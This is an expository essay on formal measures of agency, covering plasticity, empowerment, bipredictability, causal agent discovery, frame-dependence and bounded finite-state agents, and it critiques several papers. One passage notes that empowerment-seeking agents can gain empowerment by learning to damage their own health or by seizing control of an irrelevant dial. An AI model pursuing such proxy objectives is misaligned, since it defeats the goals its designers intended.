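An agent that copies its last observation for three steps, in an environment that emits fair coin tosses, has a plasticity of 2 bits and an empowerment of 0. Its first action is fixed, but its second copies $O_1$ and its third copies $O_2$, and each of these adds 1 bit of plasticity. Its empowerment is 0 because no action affects any coin toss.

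This agent learns nothing in the ordinary sense, so the word "plasticity" can mislead, because neuroscientists and machine learning researchers use it for lasting changes in synapses or network weights. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, adopts the directed-information measure but proposes reporting it alongside the size or number of parameter updates, since a high value may reflect reaction without learning.

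Agents and environments are formally symmetric, so swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns the formula for plasticity into the formula for empowerment, and vice versa. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. For example, when Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's moves are Bob's observations, so her power to influence him equals his capacity to be influenced by her. An environment that ignores actions has zero plasticity, so every agent in it has zero empowerment.

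In a deterministic environment, no agent has any plasticity, because the actions so far fix all the observations so far. Once $A_{1:i-1}$ is known, $O_{1:i-1}$ adds no information, so every term in the sum is zero. By the same argument, a deterministic agent considered on its own has zero empowerment, because its past observations fix its actions.

### A shared budget

The two flows add up to the total information that actions and observations share:

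$$I(A_{1:n}; O_{1:n}) = I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) + I(O_{1:n} \hookrightarrow A_{1:n}).$$

Massey and Massey proved this conservation law in 2005, and Abel and colleagues extend it to arbitrary windows. Since mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, the sum has an upper limit. For observations in the window $[a:b]$ and actions in $[c:d]$, they give it as

$$m = \min\{(b-a)\log_2|\mathcal{O}|,\ (d-c)\log_2|\mathcal{A}|\}.$$

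The windows include both endpoints, however, so $[a:b]$ holds $b-a+1$ symbols. Three steps are enough to break the stated limit. Let an agent toss a fair coin for each action and let the environment echo it, so that $O_i = A_i$. Empowerment is 3 bits and plasticity is 0, but the formula gives $m = 2$. For a single step it gives 0, although one press of a working light switch can carry a whole bit. The correct limit is

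$$\min\{(b-a+1)\log_2|\mathcal{O}|,\ (d-c+1)\log_2|\mathcal{A}|\}.$$

Empowerment can reach this limit of 3 bits over the three steps, but plasticity can reach only 2 bits because the first action comes before any observation.

Even after the correction, an agent can't have maximum plasticity and maximum empowerment over the same windows. But the limit applies to their sum, so an agent well below it can increase both together. The paper's remark that one quantity "strictly" determines the achievable levels of the other is too strong.

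Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of $n+1$ rooms, numbered from 0 on the left to $n$ on the right, each with a lever and a light. The mouse sees only the light in its own room, and can pull the lever or move next door. In room $i$, a pull changes the light with probability $i/n$, and otherwise a hidden coin toss sets it. In room 0 the lever does nothing, so the light always shows the result of the coin toss. In room $n$ the lever always works, so a mouse that keeps pulling it learns nothing about the coin.

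The room determines only what is possible, since a mouse that sits still on the left has no plasticity. On the right, the mouse doesn't quite have the full control that the paper describes. If the light still changes at random when nobody pulls, the mouse can force a change but can't prevent one. This gives it at most 0.32 bits of control per step, compared with 1 bit for complete control.

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, restates the budget with explicit timing. If the agent and environment interact only through a channel of at most $b$ bits, the two flows together can't exceed $b$, so widening the channel relaxes the trade-off.

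Being influenced by observations at one time can raise an agent's empowerment later. The limit allows this because it applies within a pair of windows. *Active Inference* (2026), a proposal for grading agency in AI systems by their empowerment, gives the example of a simulated agent with three actions. At first the agent can tell apart the results of only two, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After it has learned more about its surroundings, it predicts a different result for each action, and its empowerment rises to about 1.58 bits.

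### What maximising plasticity does

Researchers had methods for maximising empowerment long before anyone tried to maximise plasticity. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, supply one for MDPs whose state the agent can see. They score each step by how much the new state $s'$ reveals about the new action $a'$, given the previous state $s$ and action $a$:

$$V^*(s,a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma V^*(s',a') + \log\frac{\pi(a' \mid s,a,s')}{q(a' \mid s,a)}\right].$$

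Here $q$ is the policy's distribution over actions, averaged over the states that might have come next. The logarithm is large when the agent does something in this state that it would rarely have done in the others. Lucas and Precup prove that applying the right-hand side to any two value functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to a unique solution. They also prove that there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic.

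In a test environment with two states and two actions, the method found a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment. It would find zero empowerment in any environment, because it searches only deterministic policies, and deterministic agents always have zero empowerment. The policy with the most empowerment, by contrast, chose its action at random in both states. In a larger gridworld, one bridge led to an orderly room and another to a room where every move leads somewhere random. The plasticity-maximising agent headed for the random room, since plasticity measures how much an agent responds to new information, whether or not that information is useful.

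The equation also only approximates plasticity. Lucas and Precup found policies with equal value under it but different amounts of directed information. The gap between the two measures can be large. Suppose the states are fair coin tosses and the agent copies the toss before last. Its actions depend entirely on what it has seen, but the equation gives it a value of zero because the previous state is already known when the step is scored.

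### Testing the criterion

We can use examples to test the proposal that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are non-zero. The table gives each quantity in bits over three steps, for one system in one environment.

| System and surroundings | Plasticity | Empowerment | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier facing fair coin tosses | 2 | 0 | No |
| Coin-tosser facing an echo | 0 | 3 | No |
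| Jammed thermostat in its room | 0 | 0 | No |
| Working thermostat in its room | 1.44 | 0 | No |
| Noisy relay facing a noisy echo | 0.42 | 0.95 | Yes |

The relay repeats its last observation, and its surroundings repeat its last action, each with a 10% chance of error. Its first action is a coin toss. Successive signals from the same side differ with probability 0.18, so each later step adds $h(0.18) - h(0.1) = 0.21$ bits in each direction, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The first action adds another 0.53 bits of empowerment.

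The relay is the only system in the table that meets the criterion, even though it has no goal and no memory beyond one symbol. By the mirror result, the echo meets it too. Whenever a system meets the criterion in a particular environment, the environment also meets it, so we can't use the criterion to determine which of the two is the agent.

The working thermostat does not qualify as an agent because it is deterministic. It does qualify if empowerment is maximised over every possible agent with the same two actions. In a cold room, a device free to mix "on" and "off" could send up to 0.62 bits into the first observation, so the thermostat then has both plasticity and empowerment. But that figure describes the room and the heater, so the jammed thermostat has the same empowerment and fails only on plasticity. The proposal leaves open which sets to maximise over, and that choice determines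 whether an ordinary thermostat is an agent.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, where they train agents to seek empowerment. They separate *potential* empowerment, which belongs to a state, from *effective* empowerment, which belongs to a particular set of policies starting from that state. Their agents learn a range of skills and then move to states where many different skills work. In Crafter, a survival game, the agents built houses at night when enemies appeared. To get useful behaviour, Ji and colleagues counted only changes to the agent's inventory, because an agent can also gain empowerment over its health by learning to damage it. In an extreme case given by Csaky, an agent that maximises empowerment takes control of an irrelevant 8-bit dial instead of discovering a 4-bit hidden fact.

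### The replies, and where they lead

Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection about determinism. They first reply that plasticity concerns how the environment could have been different, and that an experimenter can create such differences by intervening. Researchers studying continual learning do this when they shuffle the labels in a dataset or switch an agent from one Atari game to another. The set $\mathcal{E}$ would then contain all the altered environments.

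This reply doesn't help under the definition as it stands, because plasticity is the *maximum* over the set of environments, and if they are all deterministic, it is zero in every one. The reply works if the experimenter picks an environment at random and treats the choice as part of a single, random environment. For example, if one environment always emits 0 and another always emits 1, the copier has no plasticity in either, but it has 1 bit when a coin toss decides which one it meets.

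Abel and colleagues' second reply is that an agent with limited memory may find a deterministic environment unpredictable. For example, an agent that remembers five observations can't recall the whole run at step seven. Capturing this would require a definition based on what the agent retains, which they leave for later. They also present the criterion as speculation and defer a full conceptual analysis.

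LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, measure influence through random intervention. They toss a coin to decide whether to flip one binary signal, then measure how much information the response gives about the toss. For a deterministic response with two possible values, the result is 1 bit if the flip changes the response and 0 if not. Flipping the working thermostat's sensor reading always changes its next action, so the inward influence is 1 bit. Flipping the command to the heater in a cold room gives an outward influence of 0.61 bits. The measure now detects influence in both directions, despite the determinism.

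The same researchers prove that such influence is necessary for one kind of task. A fair coin toss sets a challenge, a sensor registers it, a controller chooses an action, and the response must match the challenge. If the error rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half and the challenge can affect the response only through this chain, every link must carry at least $1 - h(\varepsilon)$ bits.

They also prove that it isn't sufficient. With error rates of 10%, 5% and 10% in the sensor, the controller and the actuator, the links carry 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits, both for a controller that corrects and for one that always does the opposite. The first controller succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%. No measure based on these amounts of information can distinguish them, because the difference lies in how the actions relate to the task. This is a sharper form of the relay's problem.

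Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a test that would exclude the relay. They sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems pass their input on, perhaps scaled and with added noise.
- Class II systems transform their input by a fixed rule, which may use memory.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

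Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III doesn't guarantee agency. The relay belongs to Class I. The thermostat's class is less clear, because Kagan and colleagues list the on/off thermostat under Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat, which is the same device, under Class II.

A deeper difficulty is that the boundary between the upper two classes depends on how a program is described. Even a learning program is in Class II when described as a fixed function from histories to actions, but it is in Class III when described by its changing parameters. The test can separate the two classes only by looking at the mechanism, which input-output behaviour doesn't reveal.

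### Bipredictability

A further proposal combines both directions in one number. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define the *bipredictability* of an observation $S$, an action $A$ and the resulting observation $S'$ as

$$P = \frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S) + H(A) + H(S')}.$$

The numerator can't exceed either $H(S)+H(A)$ or $H(S')$. These two quantities add up to the denominator, $C$, and the smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum, so $P \le 1/2$. If actions depend on observations, the limit falls by $I(S;A)/2C$. Hafez and colleagues measured $P$ at about 0.48 for a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, and 0.33 for 21 trained agents controlling a simulated running robot. *The Informational Cost of Agency*, a follow-up by Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), attributes the lower figure to the agents' responses to observations.

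There is a simpler explanation. In a steady run, $S$ and $S'$ are the same stream one step apart and have the same entropy, so

$$P \le \frac{H(S)}{2H(S) + H(A)}.$$

Any variation in the actions pushes this limit below one half, whether or not the actions respond to anything. When actions and observations have equal entropy, the limit is exactly 1/3. The coin-tosser facing an echo reaches 1/3 while ignoring every observation, so a value near 1/3 isn't evidence that an agent responds to what it observes.

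Hafez and colleagues also set three conditions for agency: choice, $H(A \mid S) > 0$; effect, $I(A;S' \mid S) > 0$; and a nonzero $\Delta H = H(S' \mid S,A) - H(S,A \mid S')$. The third adds little, because $\Delta H$ simplifies to $H(S') - H(S,A)$, which equals $-H(A \mid S)$ in a steady run, where $H(S') = H(S)$. It is then nonzero exactly when the first condition holds, so it is zero for a pendulum that takes no actions.

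The coin-tosser meets all three conditions because none of them requires actions to depend on observations. A trained system that always takes its top-rated action fails the first condition if that action depends only on $S$, but it would count as an agent if it occasionally acted at random.

The measure has more support as an alarm for deployed systems. Across 168 trials in which the researchers disturbed the robot or its surroundings, a monitor tracking $P$, $\Delta H$ and the two terms of $\Delta H$ detected 89.3% of the disturbances, against 44.0% for a monitor tracking reward. Its median delay was 42 measurement windows, against 184 for the reward monitor. Part of the advantage comes from tracking four signals instead of one, but $P$ alone had a median delay of only 74 windows. The follow-up wrongly takes the agents' average $\Delta H$ of $-0.56$ to mean that outcomes are harder to predict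 than their causes are to recover. By its own definition, a negative value means the opposite.

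## Why a verdict of agency depends on prior choices

So far, whether a thermostat counts as an agent has depended on which goals the observer considers, which set of agents we maximise empowerment over, and whether we describe a program by its overall rule or by its changing parameters. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that under any definition, a verdict of agency is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of such choices made before measuring the system.

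They start from four conditions. To be an agent, a system must:

- have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings;
- be the source of its own actions;
- have a goal or norm;
- adapt its behaviour in the light of that goal.

A thermostat seems to meet all four conditions. Its case forms a boundary, its own circuit switches the heater, its goal is a room at 20°C, and it switches on or off according to the temperature. But each of these statements assumes something that a frame has to specify: where the boundary runs, which causal variables to use in tracing an action to its source, what separates a meaningful goal from a trivial one, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

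The conditions come largely from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which lists three because it combines the goal and its pursuit into one. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all of them. A person's Parkinson's tremors come from the person but follow no norm, so they don't count as agency. A kitten isn't an agent while its mother warms it, because the mother drives the interaction. The original conditions are also stricter than the four above, because they require the system to define its own boundary and norms.

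### Where the boundary runs

Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of how the person acts and observes. They credit Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 essay *What Is an Agent?* with the point that the agent's boundary could plausibly include or exclude the stick. Gupta (2024) adds in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control of its environment.

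The same choice arises in software. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play a video game from a shrunken copy of the screen. We can assign the shrinking step to the agent or to the environment. The program behaves the same either way, but the choice may change which policy is optimal.

A simplified version of one of Jiang's examples shows why. A robot chooses between two doors, each of which can lead to room A or room B. The first door leads to room A with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. Pressing button $a$ in room A or button $b$ in room B earns 1, and the wrong button earns nothing. The robot's camera software discards the details that distinguish the rooms.

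If the software belongs to the environment, the agent receives the same observation in both rooms. The optimal policy is to take the first door and press $a$, which earns 0.9 on average. If the software belongs to the agent, the state of the environment includes the room. The optimal policy is then to press the matching button, which always earns 1, so both doors are equally good. The robot can't carry out this policy, and it would learn nothing about which door to take from watching a machine that could. Jiang concludes that demonstrations of optimal behaviour can be useless to a learner that perceives less than the demonstrator.

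*Bellman errors* also depend on the boundary. A Bellman error is the gap between a program's estimate of a value and the expected reward plus the discounted estimated value of the best next action. In Jiang's smallest example, two situations are equally likely, and the only action earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. The program estimates 0.5 for both. If the situations count as separate states, each estimate is wrong by 0.5. If preprocessing in the environment merges them into one state, the average reward there is 0.5 and the error is zero. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 for the merged version but only −0.5 for the other, although the program earns 0.5 in both.

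Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for the claim that such quantities depend on the boundary, but that proposition concerns whether data can verify that a set of candidate functions contains the true value function. Jiang's list of boundary-dependent quantities and example about demonstrations do support the claim.

Jiang also points out that the expected return of any fixed policy, measured from the start of a run, is the same wherever the boundary lies. So these results show that optimality depends on the boundary, but not that a system can gain or lose agency when the boundary moves. Abel and colleagues grant that the boundary condition may differ in kind from the others, because it selects which system the question is about. A hammer and its head have different weights, but that doesn't make weight relative to a frame. The argument that agency is relative to a frame therefore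 needs the other three conditions.

### A causal test for agents

Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) for the source of action. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

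This test uses more evidence than Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, which uses only a system's actual behavior and so could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right ($D$), which affects its position ($X$), which affects whether it gets the cheese ($U$):

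$$D \to X \to U.$$

The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and choosing left finds it with probability 0.3.

Each variable also has a *mechanism*, written with a tilde, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. $\tilde{X}$ sets the slipperiness of the ice, $\tilde{U}$ sets where the cheese tends to be, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule. The procedure for finding agents has four steps:

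1. Take two variables or mechanisms, and hold everything else fixed. Vary one of them, and draw an arrow from it to the other if the other's distribution changes. Repeat for every pair, in both directions.
2. For each arrow $\tilde{W} \to \tilde{V}$ between mechanisms, cut the direct effects of $W$ on other variables. If $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$, then $W$ matters for its own sake and not just for what it leads to.
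3. Restore those effects and cut the direct effects of $V$ instead. If $\tilde{V}$ now stops responding, it was responding because of what $V$ could bring about.
4. Call an arrow that passes both tests *terminal*. Label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility, and assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

Suppose we move the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. Choosing left now succeeds with probability 0.7, so the mouse changes its rule, and we draw the edge $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$. If we instead make the ice so slippery that $p = 0.25$, left also becomes the better choice, and we draw the edge $\tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}$.

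The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ is terminal because getting the cheese has no further effects in this model to cut, and the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location if its choice no longer affects its own position. The arrow from $\tilde{X}$ fails at step 2, because the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. So $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility, and $X$ is a chance variable that matters to the mouse only as a means of getting the cheese.

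Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct labels, but under strong assumptions. Any agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to set each mechanism to any deterministic rule. Separate agents must have separate utilities. In one of their examples, the procedure identifies a human and a robot that share a utility as a single agent.

If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat fails the test. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the device together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but that the training process that produced it is.

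### How the variables change the answer

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. The table applies the procedure to the mouse with different variables left out.

| Variables in the model | Choice $D$ | Position $X$ | Cheese $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$, $X$ and $U$ | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| $D$ and $X$ | Decision | Utility | Left out |
| $X$ and $U$ | Left out | Decision | Utility |
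| $D$ alone | Chance | Left out | Left out |

If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse appears to value being on the right-hand square for its own sake. If the model leaves out the mouse's choice, the mouse's position is labelled as the decision instead. In general, when a modeller omits a utility, the variables that directly cause it are labelled as utilities, and when a modeller omits a decision, the variables it directly affects are labelled as decisions.

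Kenton and colleagues give a similar example with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. When all three are included, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness makes the thermometer the utility.

All three models contain an agent, but Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in some cases, one plausible choice of variables identifies an agent and another refutes its presence. The last row of the mouse table has no agent only because it leaves out everything that the choice affects. A model that small cannot detect an agent, so it provides no evidence that none exists.

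A learning program supports their claim better. Suppose a Q-learning program controls the reversed heater over many separate episodes. It learns to leave the heater off, so if we take the learned table as its mechanism, the mechanism has adapted and the program is an agent. But we can just as accurately describe the program's whole run as a single episode. Its mechanism is then the learning rule, and the program fails the test because that rule is the same whatever the heater does.

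Kenton and colleagues use the description with many episodes, applying each change to a mechanism across all the episodes and measuring the agent's response once learning has converged. For a bandit algorithm, they show how to remove an earlier round from the graph, so that its influence on the next choice becomes a direct arrow between mechanisms. The causal test therefore requires deciding what counts as one episode and what counts as convergence.

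### Goals and adaptation

The dependence is clearest for goals, because we have to choose a principle that excludes trivial ones such as the zero reward. Abel and colleagues mention a preference for simple rewards and the maximum-entropy method, which favours the explanation of the behaviour that assumes the least. The choice of principle can reverse the verdict, as changing the number of possible goals did in the corridor example.

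Abel and colleagues' argument about adaptation starts from Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 observation that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The working thermostat is adaptive if any change of output in response to input counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts, since it always responds to the same reading in the same way. They also cite a theorem about continual learning, covered in a later section, to argue that whether any policy is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we treat as meaningful.

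That argument applies only to devices whose inputs influence their outputs. Suppose one reference behaviour alternates "on, off, on, off" and another alternates "off, on, off, on". We can describe a thermostat jammed on "on" as switching between them at every step, but these switches don't depend on what the thermostat observes. Abel and colleagues define adaptivity as the influence of inputs on outputs, so the jammed thermostat isn't adaptive under any choice of reference behaviours. If we keep the boundary around the device, it isn't an agent in any frame.

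### From dependence to arbitrariness

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They give no formal definition of a reference frame and no proof that agency depends on one, though they suspect the field already has the building blocks for both.

The argument's conclusion covers any measurement of any system's agency, but its premises are narrower. They cover "nearly all" agents for the boundary, at least some cases for the source of action, "nearly all" systems for goals and "many" for adaptation. A proof would have to close this gap. The premises don't show that the overall verdict varies for every system, and for the jammed thermostat it doesn't. They support the weaker conclusion that for many systems, "is it an agent?" has no definite answer until we specify what we mean.

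The choices that a verdict of agency depends on may not be arbitrary. Abel and colleagues repeatedly call them arbitrary, but they also ask which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as one. "Arbitrary" is too strong a word if some frames are better than others.

The most direct objection comes from their own source. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that an observer can separate a system from its environment in any number of ways. For example, a table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. But they argue that an agent's boundary can't depend on an observer, because that observer would be another agent, whose boundary would need a further observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It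 also has its own norms, since some conditions allow it to continue and others destroy it. The thermostat fails both tests, because engineers decided where the device ends and the householder chose the goal of 20°.

The regress argument is less persuasive than the example of the cell, because a reference frame doesn't need an observer. A train moves at 100 km/h relative to the platform whether or not anyone is standing there. Similarly, a system could be an agent relative to a set of variables that nobody has written down. The cell shows that there is sometimes a natural reason to prefer one boundary over the others, which counts against the choice being arbitrary.

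The definition by Barandiaran and colleagues still leaves some choices to the modeller. It treats an agent and its environment as two coupled systems with states $S$ and $E$. The agent differs from its environment in that it sometimes changes the conditions of the coupling, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff. The modeller has to choose what $S$ and $E$ contain and how long an interval to examine. The definition also excludes most artificial systems, which may be a reason to reject it for reinforcement learning. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) takes up the definition's three conditions and asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something we ascribe to them.

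A practical way to compare frames is to intervene and see which one predicts the result. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an *actor-critic* program, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their reward. Their full model contains two agents, an actor that tries to maximise the critic's estimate and a critic that tries to make its estimates accurate. A coarser model, which leaves out some variables, has a single agent pursuing reward. Both models are correct at their own level of detail.

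A third model treats only the critic as an agent, which wrongly implies that the program isn't trying to influence its environment or its reward. The causal test reveals the mistake, because the actor changes its policy when the critic's estimates change. So the number of agents depends on the frame here, but experiments can still rule some frames out.

Jiang gives another example. We can describe any random environment as deterministic by generating all its random numbers in advance and including them in its state. An agent following the optimal policy for that environment would know how every chance event will turn out. The description is mathematically valid, but it is a poor guide to what a real learner could achieve.

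Physics also has rules for converting between frames. Given the speeds of a train and a car relative to the platform, we can calculate the train's speed relative to the car. A theory of agency would need similar rules. The closest so far is how labels move between neighbouring variables when Kenton and colleagues leave one out of a model.

### An attempt to write the frame down

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, goes some way towards a formal frame, though without citing either Abel and colleagues or Kenton and colleagues. The definition takes these choices as explicit inputs:

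- a finite set of states and actions, with probabilities for what each action leads to;
- a budget that limits which actions the system can afford;
- two *lenses*, functions that select the features of a state that count as outside effects and those that identify the system as an object;
- two *horizons*, the numbers of steps over which to measure control and stability;
- a policy by which the system maintains itself.

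Given these choices, a system is an agent if it meets three conditions. There must be some states from which it can remain safe indefinitely, whatever random events occur. Its effects on the outside world must carry information about which sequence of actions it took, among those its resources allow. Its identifying features must also be stable.

To measure stability, Tsiokos starts from a label $x$, such as a position and a budget, with the hidden details randomised. The most common label after a fixed number of steps is $E(x)$. The *defect* is the fraction of labels for which applying $E$ again gives a different result:

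$$\mathrm{Def}(E) = \frac{|\{x : E(E(x)) \neq E(x)\}|}{|X|},$$

where $X$ is the set of labels.

A bad frame can make a system appear to have agency. In one example, an external schedule sets the next state of the world, and the system's own actions have no effect. The system appears to have 1 bit of control if a modeller mistakenly treats the schedule as the system's action, but 0 bits if the schedule is treated as part of the environment. The second frame is better, because changing the system's real actions would show that they don't affect the next state.

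The evidence for the framework as a whole is weak. It comes from a small simulated ring, and the underlying theory rests on Tsiokos's own preprints. In the main result, allowing the system to repair itself reduces the defect from 1 to 0. But the policy without repair always moves right, and position is part of the label, so steady movement could produce a high defect even if nothing were damaged. A separate comparison in the same paper shows the opposite pattern, with a defect of 0 without repair and 0.333 for the full system.

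The definition also omits goals, so it covers only part of what Abel and colleagues want a frame to contain. And Tsiokos assumes the division between the system's actions and its surroundings, so the modeller must choose the boundary without help from the theory.

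## Agents with finitely many internal states

A definition of convergence needs situations that repeat, but a history never occurs twice in the same run. No real agent stores its whole history, however. A computer's memory has finitely many configurations, so over a long enough run it must return to an earlier one. In their convergence paper, Abel and colleagues use these configurations in place of the missing environment states. The word "agent" again has its broad formal sense, which doesn't require a goal.

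### The definition

An *agent state* is one possible configuration of everything the agent stores. An agent $\lambda$ is a *bounded agent* if four things together reproduce its behaviour after every history:

- a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of agent states;
- a starting state $s_0$;
- a policy $\pi : \mathcal{S} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$, which gives the probability of each action in each state;
- a state-update rule $u : \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{O} \to \mathcal{S}$, which gives the next state from the current one, the latest action and the latest observation.

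In symbols,

$$\lambda(\cdot \mid h_t) = \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_t = u(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) \ \text{ for } t > 0.$$

The working thermostat needs two states, "cold" and "warm". It starts in "cold", its update rule returns the latest reading, and its policy is to heat only in "cold".

The step-by-step update is a real restriction. Suppose a different thermostat heats whenever it has recorded at least as many cold readings as warm ones. A summary with two values, "at least as many" and "fewer", is enough to choose the action. But it isn't enough to work out the next summary, because when there are fewer cold readings than warm ones, one more cold reading may or may not make the counts equal.

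No finite set of states is enough. Suppose the device were in the same state after $i$ warm readings as after some larger number $j$. If $i$ cold readings then followed in both cases, with the same actions, the device would end in the same state and choose the same action. But it must heat after $i$ warm and $i$ cold readings, and not after $j$ warm and $i$ cold readings. Every number of warm readings therefore needs its own state, so this thermostat is not a bounded agent.

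### Why everything stored counts as state

The functions $\pi$ and $u$ never change, so anything that changes during learning and affects later behaviour must be part of the state. Two copies of a program with the same weights but different step sizes are in different agent states, because they may choose the same action now but different actions after the next reward. Stored experience, an optimiser's internal variables and the position in a training schedule are also part of the state. *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP* (2021) likewise multiplies the size of its agent's memory by four, because the agent also has access to its last action (one of two) and its last reward (one of two).

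Abel and colleagues conclude that every agent implemented without access to random bits fits the definition. Their examples are DQN, which learned to play Atari games, and MuZero, which plans with a model it has learned. They use a single set of states for everything, whereas Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022) divide the agent state into parts.

Abel and colleagues define the state of a bounded Q-learning program as its table of values, step size and exploration rate. In the thermostat's room, the table has four entries, and the program must also store the last reading. If each of these six numbers takes 32 bits and the reading takes one, the state takes 193 bits, which allows about $1.3 \times 10^{58}$ states.

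No bounded agent can meet the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem for Q-learning. The theorem requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum, but a bounded agent has only finitely many step sizes to choose from. If it uses some positive step size infinitely often for a given state and action, the squares have an infinite sum. Otherwise, it takes only finitely many positive steps, and the step sizes have a finite sum. Abel and colleagues leave open whether some version of bounded Q-learning could have a comparable guarantee.

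### A five-state bandit player

In a two-armed bandit, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability $\mu_1$ and otherwise 0, and arm 2 does the same with probability $\mu_2$. Suppose the agent tries arm 1 once and then arm 2 once. If only arm 2 gave a reward of 1, the agent plays arm 2 forever; otherwise it plays arm 1 forever. The observation has to include the reward, because the update rule has no other input from the environment.

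| State | What the player has learned | Arm it plays | Next state if the arm pays 0 | Next state if the arm pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 1 | Lost | Won |
| Lost | Arm 1 paid 0 | 2 | Keep 1 | Keep 2 |
| Won | Arm 1 paid 1 | 2 | Keep 1 | Keep 1 |
| Keep 1 | Arm 1 is its choice | 1 | Keep 1 | Keep 1 |
| Keep 2 | Arm 2 is its choice | 2 | Keep 2 | Keep 2 |

These five rows replace an infinite list of histories. Four states couldn't reproduce this behaviour, because any two of the five lead to different actions, either immediately or after some reward. For example, the agent plays arm 2 in both "Lost" and "Won", but the two states lead to different arms if arm 2 pays.

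The player commits to arm 2 with probability $(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$. If $\mu_1 = 0.4$ and $\mu_2 = 0.8$, that is 0.48, so the player settles on the worse arm with probability 0.52. Its expected long-run reward is $0.48 \times 0.8 + 0.52 \times 0.4 = 0.592$ per step, slightly less than the 0.6 it would get by choosing arms at random.

More states allow a longer trial. A player that tries each arm ten times and then commits to the one that gave a reward more often, with ties going to arm 1, needs at most 212 states to track how many trials it has made and how the arms compare. With the same two arms, it commits to the better arm 96% of the time and earns an average reward of about 0.78 per step.

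A longer trial makes the player less likely to commit to the wrong arm but can't rule it out. A player that never commits also loses reward. *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas* (2020) considers a player that, from every state, has some chance of playing a worse arm on that step or the next. Since there are finitely many states, the smallest of these chances, $\epsilon$, is above zero. If the best arm's average reward is $\delta$ higher than the second best's, the player loses an average of at least $\epsilon\delta/2$ per step forever.

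### Finite-state machines and clocks

The bounded agent closely resembles a much older object, the *finite-state machine* that draws conclusions from data. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) surveys half a century of research on these machines. Such a machine has $S$ states, a transition function that maps the current state and the next data point to a new state, and a decision function that maps the state to an answer. The transition function corresponds to $u$ and the decision function to $\pi$. The main difference is that the machine's answers don't affect the data, whereas an agent's actions can affect its later observations.

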